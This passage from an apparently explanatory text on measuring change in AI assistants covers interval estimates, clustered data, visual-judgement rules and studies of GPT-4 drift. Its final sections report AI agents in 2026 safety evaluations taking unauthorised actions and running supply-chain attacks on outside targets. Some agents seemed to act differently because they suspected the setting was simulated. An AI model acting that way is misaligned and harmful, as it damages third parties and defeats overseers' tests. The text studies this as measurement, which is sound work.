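The 60 conversations in each phase therefore provide about as much information as 60/3.7, or about 16, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, or 1.92, to 13.6 points, and the margin grows to about 27, so the interval runs from about −7 to 47 points. The estimate is still 20, but the data are now also consistent with no change, or even a slight fall in initiative. With so few accounts, a statistician would use a multiplier somewhat larger than 1.96, which would widen the interval further.

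More conversations from the same accounts would hardly help. Six accounts with this correlation could never provide more information than 6/0.3 = 20 independent conversations, however many the developer collected. Sixty accounts with one conversation each would restore the original interval. She could also gain precision by using the same six accounts in both phases and calculating the change within each. The interval of −7 to 47 assumes different accounts before and after. If the accounts are the same, the lasting differences between a chatty user and a terse one cancel out, leaving only differences in how much each account changed.

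Now suppose the developer had also kept an unchanged copy, without memory, and its rate rose from 10% to 22% over the same period. Memory didn't cause that 12-point gain. If whatever did cause it affected both copies equally, it also accounts for 12 of the 20 points gained by the assistant with memory, which leaves 8 points due to memory.

Subtracting the copy's change makes the estimate fairer but less precise, because the copy's rates also vary by chance. If the copy's figures were 6 and 13 of 60 conversations, the interval for the remaining 8 points would run from about −11 to 27 with independent conversations, and from about −28 to 45 with the clustering above. If the two assistants were exact duplicates at the start, any difference between their baselines is due to chance, so the developer can ignore the baselines and compare 18 of 60 directly with 13 of 60. This narrows the interval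 to about −7 to 24 for independent conversations.

The study was too small to detect an effect of 8 points, so none of these intervals shows that memory did nothing. She would need about 470 independent conversations from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 22% and 30%. Scripted prompts and automatic coding would make that manageable.

### Judging a change by eye

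Researchers who study single cases have traditionally plotted the measurements from each session and judged by eye whether behaviour had changed. A graph makes it easy to see a slow trend or one unusual day. But critics object that the judgement is subjective, and Swoboda and colleagues treat low agreement between judges as a related problem.

Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of invented data on a child's contact with other children at break time. Observers measure contact for six days, a teacher introduces a new curriculum, and the observers measure for ten more days. Every measurement after the change is higher than the average of the first six days, so one expert may see a clear effect. Another may notice that contact was already increasing and conclude that the trend simply continued. Swoboda and colleagues expect that researchers would probably reach different conclusions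 from this graph.

Their remedy is a rule that Fisher, Kelley and Lomas published in 2003, the *conservative dual-criterion method*. The researcher calculates two lines from the baseline and extends them across the later phase. One is flat, at the baseline's average, and the other continues the baseline's trend. She shifts both by a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction of the expected effect, because the method gave too many false alarms without this shift. She then counts the later points that lie beyond both lines. A table lists how many are needed to conclude that behaviour has changed, such as five out of five, seven out of eight or eight out of ten. In the break-time example, only six of the ten points are above both lines, so the test does not show a systematic change.

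The developer's daily counts from the previous section pass easily. Her six baseline counts average 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the shifted level line is at about 2.9. The trend line slopes slightly downwards. All five later counts are 8 or more, far above both lines. If each point had been equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of all five falling above would have been 1/32, or about 3%. The chance of four or more falling above would have been about 19%, so the rule requires all five.

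Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in that calculation. It treats the points as independent, although measurements on neighbouring days tend to be alike, and it assumes each point has an even chance of success, which isn't true when a point has to clear two lines. They therefore avoid calling any result statistically significant. They also point out that the rule can detect a systematic change but can't show that the treatment caused it. The rule may settle a disagreement between two experts about whether the assistant's rate rose, but they would need a better study design to settle whether memory was responsible.

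### Lost ability or a new habit

The best-known study of change in an assistant is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which appeared when many users suspected that ChatGPT had got worse. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers said it was unclear when and how OpenAI updated these models, but they could put the same questions to both versions of each because OpenAI had kept dated snapshots. They studied answers to set questions rather than initiative. The models are long obsolete, but the argument over the results is still useful for anyone choosing test items.

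The result that attracted the most attention came from a test on 1,000 whole numbers, half of them prime and half composite. The model was prompted to reason step by step and then answer whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a shift in answering habit had been mistaken for a loss of ability. The breakdown of the answers supports them, because in June GPT-4 called almost every number composite. Chen and colleagues give the share as 99.7%, but the two figures they add come to 98.7%, which also fits the accuracy they report. GPT-4 was therefore right about nearly all composites and about 2% of primes, and its accuracy of 51.1% mostly reflects the test's even split between the two. It would have seemed almost perfect on a test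 of composites alone, and a test of primes alone would have suggested that it had lost the ability completely.

Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's worked answers and found the reasoning mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven, so that version was not just guessing in the opposite direction. The biggest change by June was that the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap about a quarter as large as when it did. We can't tell from these answers how well the June version would have done if it had written out the steps. A user who needed correct answers was worse off either way, but finding that GPT-4 ignores a request to show its reasoning is different from finding that it can no longer recognise primes.

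GPT-4's answers in the programming test show either a steep decline or a possible improvement, depending on whether they are scored on following the required format or on the quality of the code. Chen and colleagues submitted its solutions to 50 easy problems directly to an online judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, although it had been told to return only code. With the marks removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, that improvement could conceivably be luck.

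A test of initiative can mislead because of its prompts or its scoring rule. If every prompt contains something worth mentioning, as in ProactBench, an assistant that has simply begun to add a warning to every reply will seem to have become more perceptive. The developer should also include prompts that call for no unrequested additions, and report results for the two kinds separately. If a program counts initiative by searching for "Would you like me to", and an update makes the assistant write "I can also" instead, the measured rate will drop sharply even though the assistant makes as many offers as before.

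Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, which answered 27% of the questions differently. To see how much answers varied by chance, without any update, they ran each version twice. The March version's answers differed between its two runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so most of the 27% must have come from the update.

An average can also hide change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different because the June version had corrected some errors and made new ones. An assistant could stop mentioning train clashes and start commenting on its user's spending while its initiative rate stayed at 10%. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would reveal this.

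Two snapshots can't show whether a change came suddenly or gradually. *ChatLog* (2023) kept monthly and daily records of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 language benchmarks. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, below 5%, on some common benchmarks. They had found a 33-point fall on prime numbers, and the choice of questions probably accounts for much of the difference. Neither a large shift on one narrow task nor stable scores on common benchmarks is good evidence of whether an assistant has changed in general.

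### A rate without a change, and a difference between models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Two of its results from 2026 concern actions that agents took without being asked, and they support different kinds of claim. The earlier result came from a security exercise in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against outside people or organisations.

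The pooled rate across the seven models is 8.2%. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. But one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single early act may have made several others more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The rate also varied widely between models. It was 9 of 43 runs for Claude Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the other five.

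These figures do not show that agents have become more likely to act this way. AISI says it had not seen such risks so clearly before, but it had no monitoring designed to catch them during a run, so it could have missed earlier cases. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds the rate in comparable older runs, it will have something like a baseline, though a weaker one because the records were not made for that purpose.

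In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's models into simulated security exercises and counted how often they completed an attack on a target outside the exercise. The rate was 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

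Astra and Sol faced mostly the same conditions. The institute's researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, ran each five times with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios, so its result of zero is less comparable. Another model simulated the surroundings and could rewind a run to correct its own mistakes, so no two runs were quite alike.

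Chance can't account for the gap between Astra and Sol. Five runs of one scenario are a cluster, like ten conversations on one account, and AISI has published a statistical framework, HiBayES, for evaluations with this layered structure. In the worst case, all five runs of a scenario always end the same way, so the 500 runs count as only 100 independent runs. Even then, the difference of about 23 points would have an interval of roughly 13 to 33, which excludes zero.

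The gap is harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues note that Astra remarked more often than the older models that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. It may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real, but they can't tell how much of the increase this explains. Astra's stated reasons are also uncertain evidence, because it sometimes pointed to flaws that did not exist. For example, it counted a 64-character code as 63 characters. Skill may also matter, because in some runs the model ran out of turns before it could finish. A more capable model might therefore complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to start them.

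OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes the simulation on its staff's coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that weaken this claim, although the system card describes them. Both results can be correct, because most of the coding tasks probably gave a model little reason to exceed its scope, whereas AISI's scenarios were meant to tempt it to do so.

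The kind of task doesn't fully explain the disagreement. OpenAI also ran its test with difficult and impossible tasks, and Astra, unlike Sol, never went beyond its target in them. AISI's test seems to involve the same temptation, but it ranks the two models in the opposite order. Astra may have learned to behave well only in situations close to OpenAI's test, or the two tests may count different acts. Running both models on both sets of scenarios with a single scoring rule would help to tell these explanations apart.

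A comparison between two models varies every difference between them at once. Souly and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only one sentence. In the ten scenarios where Astra had gone out of bounds most often in early testing, they added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the user's message. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The model, tools and scenarios were the same, so this comes close to the design with an unchanged copy. The added sentence is by far the most likely cause of the drop, at least in these ten scenarios, which had the most out-of-bounds behaviour to prevent.
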